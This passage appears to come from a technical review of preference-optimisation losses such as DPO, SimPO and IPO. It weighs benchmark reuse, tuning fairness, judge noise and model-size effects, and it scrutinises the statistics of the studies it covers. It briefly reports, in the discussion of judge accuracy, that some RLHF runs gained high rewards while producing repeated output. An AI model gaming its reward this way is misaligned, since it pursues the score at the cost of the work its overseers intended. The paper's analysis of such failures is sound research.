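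Both papers propose a way to reuse a test set safely by revealing less about it. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout compares a model's average on the training data with its average on the test data. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training average. If they differ by more than a randomised threshold, the analyst sees the test average with a little noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Thresholdout prevented the false result in the pure-noise experiment. In theory, the number of questions the analyst can ask is exponential in the size of the test set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

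Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a method for leaderboards, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the paired difference. With k entries and n prompts, the leaderboard's error then grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the contestant chooses the entries. This rate is of little use as an error bar for a chat benchmark, since with 24 entries, 805 prompts and a constant of one it would come to 23 points. Reusing a benchmark may still do less harm in practice than in theory, because researchers who ignore small fluctuations and build only on clear improvements are already roughly following the Ladder's rule.

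### What rebuilt tests and Kaggle contests showed

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of reuse had made the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet less reliable. They repeated the original procedures for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could, then tested a decade's worth of models on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

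Every model did worse on the new images than on the old ones, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and each additional point on the old test went with 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 on the new ImageNet test. This is evidence against overfitting as the cause of the drop, because if researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

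Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. They had asked paid workers which images matched a label. When the new test included only images that most workers accepted, average ImageNet accuracy was about two points higher than on the original test. When the new test best matched the original acceptance rates, accuracy was about twelve points lower. They also note that reuse could have inflated all the models' scores by the same amount, since this would not have changed the ranking.

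Kaggle contests avoid the problem of harder images because Kaggle splits each test set at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and Kaggle uses the private part for the final ranking. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two parts across 120 contests. They examined contests scored by accuracy in most detail and found that public and private scores agreed closely in nearly all of them. The top 10% of entries showed some signs of overfitting, generally worth less than about one percentage point.

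Many of the gaps were larger than chance alone would produce, particularly among the best entries, so the contestants had probably adapted to the public data a little. The effect was too small to matter much. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls this result a deep surprise, given that thousands of teams had used the same data.

### Whether small judged benchmarks are as safe

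This reassurance partly carries over to chat benchmarks. Training a language model is expensive, which limits the number of tries, and the choice of prompts mostly helps or hurts variants of one method together. The image and Kaggle results make it unlikely that reusing a benchmark could by itself produce a lead as large as SimPO's on Mistral-Base.

The comparison is weaker for smaller leads, mainly because chat benchmarks have fewer items. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) argues that testing many models on one set is little cause for concern if nobody used the set to design them, because test sets in machine learning typically have at least 10,000 items. AlpacaEval 2 has 805, which makes its standard error 3.5 times as large as that of a 10,000-item set. The four most popular accuracy contests that Roelofs and colleagues studied had public test sets of about 3,000 to more than 500,000 items.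 One of the few contests with a substantial gap between public and private scores had a public test set of 90 items, close to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. Roelofs and colleagues set that contest aside as an outlier, but it may be the more relevant case for a chat benchmark.

The models that kept their order on the new images also mostly had scores that were far apart. Near the top of ImageNet, the order changed. The first-place model, with 82.9%, fell to third on the new images, and the fourth-place model, with 82.5%, rose to first, although both scored 72.2%. Papers on preference optimisation often report leads of one or two points on a test much noisier than ImageNet.

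Kaggle also hides the answers to its test items, whereas AlpacaEval's prompts are public. A team can run the AlpacaEval judge on its own model's answers, read the ones that lost, and change its training data accordingly. The losing answers give the team far more information than a single score. Scoring against image labels also doesn't reward style, so neither study could have detected models that had learned to match a judge's stylistic preferences.

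Hochlehnert and colleagues found a pattern on small mathematics tests that looks more like the overfitting Recht and colleagues failed to find. LIMR, a model trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 30.7 on AIME 2024 against 20.7 for its starting model, but on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 it scored 7.8 against 8.7. Oat-Zero, trained from the same model, gained 7.3 points on the 2024 problems and 0.1 on the 2025 ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this a troubling sign of overfitting. Repeated testing on the 2024 problems is one possible cause, but the newer problems were also harder for these models, and some of the older ones may have been in the training data.

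## Comparisons that retune every method under one protocol

Badly chosen settings for the rival method could explain SimPO's 6.4-point lead on Mistral-Base, though luck and selection are unlikely to. Several groups have therefore retrained the competing methods and searched for good settings for each.

### Tuning as part of the method

DPO is a template that can't be run until someone chooses a learning rate, a β and a number of passes over the data. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) argue in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* that the procedure for choosing such values, including the range searched, is part of the method's definition. On this view, the same loss with two different search procedures counts as two methods.

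They demonstrated the point with AdamW, a standard algorithm for updating a network's weights. They trained networks with 100 settings drawn from a narrow range and 100 from a broad range that contained it. Then they simulated a researcher who tried 20 settings from one range and kept the best. The narrow range gave the better median result on all eight training tasks. For one image classifier, the error rate was 23.3% with the narrow range and 24.3% with the broad one. An unlimited search of the broad range would have done at least as well as the narrow one, but 20 tries were too few to cover it. A researcher who tuned a new method over the narrow range and a rival over the broad one could therefore report a one-point improvement even if the two methods were identical.

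Giving every method the same fixed settings does not solve the problem. Dahl and colleagues tested four algorithms and found that, for each one, even the best settings shared across tasks were at least 17% worse on some task than settings tuned for that task. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained models of several sizes on a dense grid of settings and similarly concluded that DPO needs separate tuning for each model, dataset and evaluation.

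### Eight losses from the same starting model

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first trained each model on about 208,000 conversations from the public UltraChat dataset and used the resulting SFT model as the starting point for every loss. They then trained with each loss on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, trying at least six values of β and, in most cases, four learning rates.

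They class DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO as pairwise because these losses depend only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. They class the other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, as pointwise. A pointwise loss separately raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's.

ORPO and ASFT needed changes to fit this scheme. Both normally combine SFT and preference training in one stage, and neither has a β. They score an answer by its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability adjusted for length. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved SFT into a separate stage and multiplied the log-odds by β. In a preliminary test on the 8B model, the separate stage raised ORPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8 to 24.1, slightly above DPO's 23.4. In the main 8B experiment, tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 gained ORPO 3.46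 points and ASFT 8.27, which would normally be enough to present a loss as new.

The table gives the results for the two Llama models. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and the MT-Bench judge was Kimi K2.5.

| Loss | Type | 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, AlpacaEval 2, mean of best three settings | 8B, Arena-Hard | 8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
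| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.36 | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.33 | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.62 | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.63 | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

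On the 3B model, all eight losses scored within 1.1 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2. On the 8B model, the four pairwise losses scored within 1.4 points of each other, with a standard error of about 0.8 for each score. The losses were also close on an easier task, summarising Reddit posts with the 3B model. GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to the reference summary in 90 to 93% of cases for seven of the losses, and in 87% for ASFT.

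SimPO's lead over DPO shrank with both methods retuned under one protocol. In the closest setting from Meng and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-Base, SimPO led by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. In the retuned comparison, it led by 0.8 and 2.5. Both methods scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than in the original comparison, but DPO gained 8.6 points and SimPO gained 5.7.

On Mistral 7B the change is larger still. Cal-DPO scored lowest of the pairwise losses on AlpacaEval 2, at 22.48, and SimPO scored 23.05, so SimPO's lead over DPO was less than 0.6 points instead of the original 6.4. The lead may have shrunk because DPO was tuned over smaller values of β. DPO did best at β = 0.005 on Mistral and 0.003 on the 8B Llama, whereas Meng and colleagues' search went no lower than 0.01. A better starting model can't be the reason, because this SFT model scored 6.9 and theirs scored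 8.4. The two groups' training set-ups differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that β made the difference, but poor tuning of DPO is now a likely explanation for much of SimPO's original lead.

One difference between the methods is still clear. On Mistral, SimPO scored 22.3 on Arena-Hard and IPO scored 15.9, with confidence intervals well apart, although IPO led on AlpacaEval 2 by 24.5 to 23.1.

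### How strong the case for pairwise losses is

On the 8B model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on all the benchmarks. To check whether such a split could be due to chance, Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test. Eight losses can form two labelled groups of four in

$$\binom{8}{4} = \frac{8!}{4!\,4!} = 70$$

ways. If the distinction between pairwise and pointwise made no difference, the true grouping would be just one of these 70 equally likely groupings. The p-value is the share of groupings in which the first group's average lead is at least as large as the lead actually observed. When all four pairwise losses score above all four pointwise ones, only the true grouping qualifies, so p = 1/70, or 0.014. No result can give a smaller value. A perfect split with a gap of half a point and one with a gap of fifty points both give 0.014.

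The 8B results reached this minimum p-value on Arena-Hard, on MT-Bench, and on AlpacaEval 2 with and without length control. The 3B results reached it on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2 without length control, but p was 0.057 on AlpacaEval 2 with length control and 0.443 on MT-Bench. A Bonferroni correction for these eight tests would require p below 0.00625, which is impossible in a test on eight losses. The four 8B results also come from the same eight trained models, so they are not independent.

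The grouping is open to question. Cal-DPO counts as pointwise, but its loss contains a DPO-like term for the difference between the two answers as well as separate terms for each. Without Cal-DPO, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/35, or 0.029.

ORPO and ASFT make a cleaner comparison because, in their modified forms, they differ only in that ORPO's loss is pairwise and ASFT's is pointwise. Both use log-odds, have a tunable β and follow the same SFT stage. ORPO scored 7.4 points higher on the 8B model, far more than the error. The difference also appeared in mathematics, where answers are checked against a key instead of by a judge. On Qwen 2.5 14B, models trained with pairwise losses averaged 31.5 to 32.8% across six tests, and those trained with pointwise losses averaged 30.8 to 31.0%. On the 7B version, the two groups' scores overlapped.

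Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the pattern by what happens when training adds the same amount c to the scores of both answers to a prompt. A pairwise loss doesn't change, because the difference between the scores stays the same. With r_w and r_l for the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and β set to 1, ASFT's loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}}{dc} = \sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$$

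This is zero only if the two σ terms sum to one. A pointwise loss therefore uses part of the model's capacity to move the average score for each prompt, which doesn't help rank the answers. This should hurt ranking most on tasks of medium difficulty. On easy tasks the model has spare capacity, and on very hard ones it can't learn the difficult rankings with either kind of loss.

In a toy experiment, the gap between the two kinds of loss appeared in networks with about three hidden units and disappeared above four. There was no gap when the data had no prompt-specific offsets. These results support the mechanism, but they are weaker evidence about language models, because comparing the sizes of the toy networks to those of language models is a loose analogy. Measurements on the real models fitted the theory at 8B but were mixed at 3B.

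### Which data picked the winning settings

Each loss's headline score on AlpacaEval 2 is the highest length-controlled score in its grid. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore appear to have chosen the settings on the same benchmark they reported, which biases the headline scores upward. They had 2,000 UltraFeedback validation examples, but used them to measure KL divergence.

This bias affects the order within the pairwise group more than the gap between the pairwise and pointwise groups. ORPO's best setting scored 28.25, the highest on the 8B model, but its three best settings averaged only 25.67, the lowest such average of the four pairwise losses. That is still well above the best pointwise average, 22.75. The gap between the groups also appears on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which do not appear to have been used to choose the settings.

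The search budgets also differed. On the 8B model, the main grid had 36 combinations for NCA, 24 for ORPO, 18 for DPO and only 7 for SimPO, which ran at a single learning rate. NCA had the largest search but scored below every pairwise loss, so extra tuning can't explain the pairwise lead. A fuller search might have raised SimPO's score.

A more serious concern is that many of the best learning rates lay at the edge of the grid, so better ones may lie outside it. On the 8B model, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate tested, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest. On Mistral, all four pairwise losses did best at the lowest. If the three pointwise losses do better at even lower rates, part of the pairwise lead on the 8B model would disappear.

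It is cleaner to choose settings without using benchmark scores. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chose DPO settings and checkpoints by their win rates against the SFT model on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, without using AlpacaEval scores. This requires extra judging. Computing the DPO loss on held-out pairs would be less work, but Mahadik found that the settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those that did best on benchmarks. A team that does select on the benchmark can at least disclose it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that its confidence intervals do not adjust for the selection of configurations.

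### Seventeen algorithms with 27 settings each

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) covered more methods in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* but measured them less precisely. They carried out more than 3,500 training runs on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. Their seventeen algorithms included DPO, IPO and reinforcement-learning methods such as PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO, in which the model generates answers and learns from a reward model's scores. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so it is not quite the method the other studies tested.

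Each algorithm had three settings with three values each, or 27 combinations. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Spangher and colleagues first picked the best runs by reward and by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. They then used a larger Gemma model, with 7 billion parameters, to compare each winner with the SFT model on 200 prompts, so the final test was at least partly separate from the selection.

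The win rates against the SFT model for some of the algorithms were:

| Algorithm | Summarisation | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning (imitating the best of several samples) | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If the results are unpaired, GRPO's six-point lead over DPO on summarisation is only 1.3 standard errors of the difference. DPO's 18-point lead over IPO on the second task is 3.7 standard errors, too large to dismiss as noise. Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently top-performing algorithms, but its 51% win rate on that task is no better than chance.

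They also put the judge's accuracy at 70%. If the judge's mistakes were random, a model whose answers are truly better on a share p of prompts would get an observed win rate of

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

A true difference of ten points between two models would then shrink to four, about the size of the standard error. The observed rate would also exceed 70% only by luck, yet GRPO reached 75%. This could be luck, but the judge may also have been more accurate on these pairs, or its mistakes may have favoured the trained models. The last possibility is a concern because some runs in the study earned high rewards while producing the same output repeatedly.

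The tuning budgets may also have been less equal than the design suggests. The published best settings include a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for several algorithms, but the stated grid contains only 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, so some algorithms evidently had a different search from the one described.

### Which parts of a loss help

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) identified seven components in which DPO variants differ and added them to DPO one at a time, rather than ranking complete methods. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and built the preference pairs as Meng and colleagues had. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows the average change in win rate across both judges, with and without length control.

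| Component | What it does | Added to DPO | Added to DPO with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | Divides each log-ratio by the answer's length | +1.76 | |
| Mixed reference | Blends the SFT reference with SimPO's fixed margin | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Contextual scaling | Weights prompts by how predictable their answers are | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling | Uses rewards to filter the candidate answers | +0.09 | −0.93 |
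| Margin | Demands a fixed lead for the preferred answer | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Link function | Replaces DPO's logistic loss with IPO's squared error | −1.21 | |
| SFT loss | Also trains directly on the preferred answer | | −2.26 |

Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from noise, given standard errors of about 0.8 points for length-controlled scores and 1.5 for raw ones. Length normalisation helped most. The mixed reference helped only when combined with it, so testing each component alone would have missed that gain.

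The mixed reference also shows how closely DPO and SimPO are related. With a(y) for an answer's average log-probability per token, as in the SimPO loss, and a_ref(y) for the same average under the reference model, the expression inside σ becomes

$$\beta\big[a(y_w)-a(y_l)\big] - \alpha\beta\big[a_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)-a_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big] - (1-\alpha)\gamma$$

Setting α = 0 gives SimPO, and α = 1 gives DPO with length normalisation. Zhao and colleagues got their best results at α = 0.25.

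The final method, RainbowPO, combines length normalisation, the mixed reference and contextual scaling. After three passes over the data, it had a length-controlled score of 51.66 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, against 48.40 for a retuned SimPO and 43.65 for a retuned DPO. After one pass, RainbowPO and SimPO were almost level at 48.08 and 47.96, and SimPO scored slightly higher with the Llama judge. RainbowPO's advantage over SimPO thus depends on longer training, from which SimPO gained little.

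Part of the improvement also came from a change outside the loss. Changing the warm-up, the phase at the start of training in which the learning rate rises, added 1.1 points. It is unclear whether the mixed reference is necessary, because removing it from the finished method lowered the GPT-4 Turbo score by 1.1 points but raised the Llama score by 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 as their validation metric and searched greedily, settling the most important choices first. Each step therefore built on choices fitted to the same 805 prompts. The total gain of almost ten points over their first DPO model is too large to be luck, but gains of about one point from individual steps could be.

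### Comparing whole ranges of settings

The studies so far compare methods at their best settings, which a user with little computing power may never find. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their name for DPO with length normalisation, across the whole range of settings. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one set of safety and helpfulness preferences, tested it on prompts from another, and scored the answers with a reward model. The experiments used roughly 86,000 GPU hours.

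At their best settings, the three methods had nearly the same average reward. In direct comparisons, SimPO's answer scored higher on 51.1% of prompts and DPO's on 47.5%. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's. Ahrabian and colleagues also compared the models at each method's 75th-percentile setting, which beats three quarters of the settings tried. The share of prompts on which DPO's answer scored higher than SimPO's fell to 44.3%. They concluded that SimPO is the best starting point, mainly because it is less sensitive to its settings.

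The 75th percentile is roughly what a researcher can expect from the best of two or three random tries. Unlike the maximum, it doesn't tend to rise just because a method gets more tries. This matters because the grid had 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings but only five values of β for DPO.

However, a percentile depends on which settings the grid contains. Two of DPO's five β values were 0.3 and 0.5, although lower values worked better, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. Replacing these two values with 0.003 and 0.005, which are close to the best values in the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, might have made DPO look more robust. It might also have made DPO look less robust, because DPO's results varied more as β fell.

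### Where the studies agree and conflict

Retuning reduced SimPO's lead over DPO in some settings but not all. The table compares the original length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores with those from the closest later experiment.

| Experiment | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 6.4 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Mistral 7B | above 22.48 | 23.05 | under 0.6 |
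| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 26.82 | 27.65 | 0.8 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-Instruct, relabelled pairs | 48.2 | 53.7 | 5.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3-Instruct | 43.65 | 48.40 | 4.8 |

SimPO's remaining lead over DPO on Llama-3-Instruct is mostly due to its shorter answers. Without length control, Zhao and colleagues measured 44.6 for SimPO and 43.9 for DPO, and SimPO's answers were about a fifth shorter. Ahrabian and colleagues found much the same with a different model, dataset and scorer. SimPO's most consistent advantage over a well-tuned DPO is therefore that it gives answers of similar rated quality in fewer words. This benefit is narrower than the original scores suggested.

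The last two rows also show that scores from different laboratories are of little use for comparing methods. SimPO scored 5.3 points lower in the later experiment than in the earlier one, a larger difference than RainbowPO's lead over SimPO. The untrained starting model also scored lower, at 22.9 instead of 26.0, so the evaluation set-ups probably differed.

The studies disagree on IPO. It matched or beat DPO on the 8B Llama, lowered DPO's scores by 1.2 points in the component study, and trailed DPO by 18 points on one of Spangher and colleagues' two tasks. Results for length normalisation are also mixed. It was the most useful component in RainbowPO, but it hardly changed the best average reward on Phi-3, and on the 8B Llama the two losses without it, DPO and IPO, did about as well as the two with it. Meng and colleagues had already found that it helped with one dataset and hurt with another,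 so the data may explain part of this disagreement.

None of the four studies found a loss that clearly beat a well-tuned DPO in every setting. In a larger comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) also found that none of 20 DPO variants was significantly better than DPO.

### What equal budgets cannot settle

If every method gets the same number of tries, methods with more settings to tune get a less thorough search. With 24 tries, a researcher can test six values of β at four learning rates for DPO. SimPO also has the margin γ, so the same 24 tries have to cover three settings and leave larger gaps between the values. Giving SimPO more tries would cover its range better but would also give it more chances of a lucky score. Which choice is better depends on whether the aim is to find the best possible result or the likely result for a user with a fixed budget.

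Equal budgets also leave the luck of each training run in place, unless researchers retrain the chosen settings with new seeds.

Retuning cannot undo selection that happened before a method was published. Dahl and colleagues point out that publication bias can act as a hidden form of tuning. If researchers try many losses on UltraFeedback and publish the ones that do well on AlpacaEval 2, the formula has been fitted to that dataset and benchmark. A later study that gives every loss the same tuning budget on that dataset and benchmark will preserve this advantage.

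## Whether a ranking survives a new task, model size, seed or dataset

Even a fair comparison ranks losses only for the models, data and tests it used. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses and found that they performed almost equally well on the smaller Llama but not on the larger one, so results from one model may not hold for another.

Xiaoyi Li studied such changes more widely in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, with about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 chat models of four sizes. All the methods used the same code and learning rate. The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and the model itself wrote both answers in each preference pair. The main test was GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, scored against an answer key rather than by a judge. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect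 the scores.

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The 1.5B figures are averages over three seeds.

| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.56 | 33.97 | 33.97 | 34.50 | 33.81 | 26.08 |
| 1.5B | 31.16 | 54.36 | 49.08 | 52.24 | 51.15 | 38.67 |
| 3B | 10.69 | 18.35 | 14.44 | not run | 15.31 | 6.90 |
| 7B | 75.82 | 76.42 | 83.85 | 81.35 | 80.21 | 85.82 |

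SFT learned from GSM8K's reference solutions and the preference methods learned from the model's own answers, so the SFT column differs from the others in training data as well as loss.

### From school mathematics to other tests

The choice of method made a large difference on GSM8K but very little on the other benchmarks. At 1.5B, SGRPO, a version of GRPO, scored highest on GSM8K with 58.0%, 19.3 points above SimPO, which scored lowest. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 0.54 points. The gap was 0.47 points on the average of three general tests of science questions and everyday reasoning (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande).

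Li also reports that the ranking changed on MATH, with SimPO rising from last to second and SGRPO falling from first to fourth. But each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so the order on MATH means very little. The scores do show that SGRPO lost its large lead over DPO, which was 8.9 points on GSM8K and 0.08 on MATH. Li's explanation is that much of the difference on GSM8K comes from how the models present their answers, and that presentation helps less on harder problems.

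SimPO's very low score accounts for more than half of the 19.3-point spread on GSM8K. Without SimPO, the spread is 8.9 points, still far larger than on the other tests.

The general tests are weaker evidence because there were no gains to compare across methods. No trained 1.5B model's average on these tests differed from the untrained model's by more than 0.29 points, which is unsurprising because the training data contained only school mathematics. The experiment therefore can't show that, with broader training data, the choice of algorithm is "entirely irrelevant" outside the training distribution, as Li concludes. UltraFeedback, for example, contains many kinds of prompts, and a loss that helps a model learn more from them could plausibly improve its scores on many kinds of tests.

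The 7B results were similar. Scores differed by up to 9.4 points on GSM8K and up to 0.71 points on the general tests. SimPO scored highest on GSM8K but had the lowest average on the general tests.

### SimPO's move from last place to first

SimPO was the worst of the five methods at 1.5B and the best at 7B, while SFT went from first to last. Nine of the ten pairs of methods changed order. Li advises practitioners to test methods at the model size they intend to use, because results at 3B or below do not predict those at 7B.

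These scores depend on how the software finds a model's answer. Strict matching counts an answer only if it is in the prescribed format. Flexible matching looks for a number in the output even if the format is wrong. The table compares the two methods, using single training runs.

| Model | Strict matching | Flexible matching |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 10.69 | 62.93 |
| 3B, SFT | 18.04 | 44.28 |
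| 3B, DPO | 16.45 | 42.91 |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.90 | 40.56 |
| 7B, SFT | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| 7B, IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| 7B, KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 |

The untrained 3B model appears worse at mathematics than the 1.5B model because it rarely used the required format, although it could evidently solve most of the problems.

Whether training helped depends on the matching rule. SFT and DPO raised the 3B model's score by about six or seven points under strict matching, but all three methods lowered it by 19 to 22 points under flexible matching. Li describes post-training as partly repairing the format problem, since SFT cut the gap between the two scores from 52 points to 26. But only 7 points of that reduction came from a higher strict score, and the other 19 came from a lower flexible score.

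At 7B, SimPO ranks first of five methods under strict matching but fourth under flexible matching, where DPO ranks first. At 1.5B, both matching rules give the same ranking, with SFT first and SimPO last. From 1.5B to 7B, nine of the ten pairs of methods change order under strict matching, but only six do under flexible matching. SFT falls from first to last under both rules, but SimPO rises by only one place under flexible matching.

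Flexible matching is also an imperfect measure of mathematical ability. The 7B SimPO model gave the right number in the right format on 85.82% of problems (its strict score), but its flexible score was 80.97%, so flexible matching must have missed some correct answers. Li takes the higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting, but the model may equally have added unnecessary text after its answer, causing the software to pick up a later number.

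Better formatting is useful if another program has to read the answers, but a ranking based on it is weak evidence of which method improves a model's mathematics more.

Two other things changed along with model size. Li gave the 1.5B and 7B models eight worked examples before each problem and the 0.5B models none. Li also trained the 7B models with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained 3B models both ways and found little difference. SFT scored 18.35 with full training and 18.04 with LoRA, and SimPO scored 6.90 with both. This is some evidence that LoRA was not the cause, but formatting failures dominate the 3B scores and could hide an effect on mathematics. Full training at 7B would have settled the question, but it was beyond Li's budget.

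### Why SimPO did not get a fair trial

Li ran SimPO with a β of 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues used a β of 2.0 or 2.5. A β of 0.1 is common for DPO, but DPO multiplies it by a log-ratio summed over the whole answer, while SimPO multiplies it by a per-token average. For an answer of 150 tokens, DPO's β of 0.1 has the same effect as a multiplier of 15 on the per-token average.

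The SimPO loss asks for a lead of γ in reward. With a(y) again standing for an answer's average log-probability per token, the preferred answer meets this demand when

$$a(y_w) - a(y_l) > \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

With Li's settings, the right-hand side is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so the model would have to make the preferred answer's tokens e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the rejected answer's, on geometric average. Since a log-probability can't exceed zero, the rejected answer's average log-probability would have to fall below −5. That is a typical token probability of under 0.7%, which is so low that only near-gibberish gets it. With β = 2 and the same margin, the required ratio is e^0.25, or about 1.28, which is easy to reach.

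An unreachable margin changes what the model learns. Each pair's influence on training is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(\gamma - \beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)]\big)$$

When the two answers are equally probable, this weight is 0.62 for either value of β. Once the preferred answer leads by 1, a wide lead, the weight drops to 0.18 with β = 2 but only to 0.60 with β = 0.1. Li's SimPO runs therefore kept pushing apart the answers in pairs the model already ranked correctly, almost as hard as in pairs it ranked wrongly. SimPO also has no reference model to limit the damage. This may be why SimPO left the 3B model worse than before training, although only a rerun with a higher β could confirm it.

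The paper describes the settings in its comparison of DPO variants as each method's published defaults, but the β of 0.1 it lists for SimPO is not the published default. SimPO's poor results at 1.5B are therefore evidence against one unusual configuration, not evidence that SimPO does badly on small models in general. The same configuration got the highest strict score at 7B, and it is unclear why it worked better on the larger model. With a better β, SimPO might not have been last at 1.5B, and the ranking might not have reversed so dramatically between the two sizes.

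### Twenty variants with five seeds each

In the largest part of the study, Li trained DPO and 19 variants on the 1.5B model, with five seeds each, and compared every variant with DPO. After a Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons, a difference counted as significant only if p < 0.0026. The table shows some of the GSM8K results under strict matching.

| Loss | Mean score | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
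|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li advises practitioners to use ordinary DPO.

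Li compares the result with *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), in which Lucic and colleagues tested generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. Researchers had proposed many new losses for these networks too, and most did no better than the original under controlled conditions. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar result in a small experiment on two tasks of writing Amazon reviews. IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO, and in several cases their reviews matched the reference reviews noticeably less well.

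But a failure to find significant differences is only informative if the experiment could have found them. The chance of detecting a real difference is called the power of a test. It depends on the size of the difference relative to the variation between runs, which statisticians express as

$$d = \frac{\text{difference between the means}}{\text{standard deviation between runs}}$$

The test statistic t divides the observed difference by its standard error. With n runs of each method, the values of t that repeated experiments would produce centre roughly on

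$$d\,\sqrt{n/2}$$

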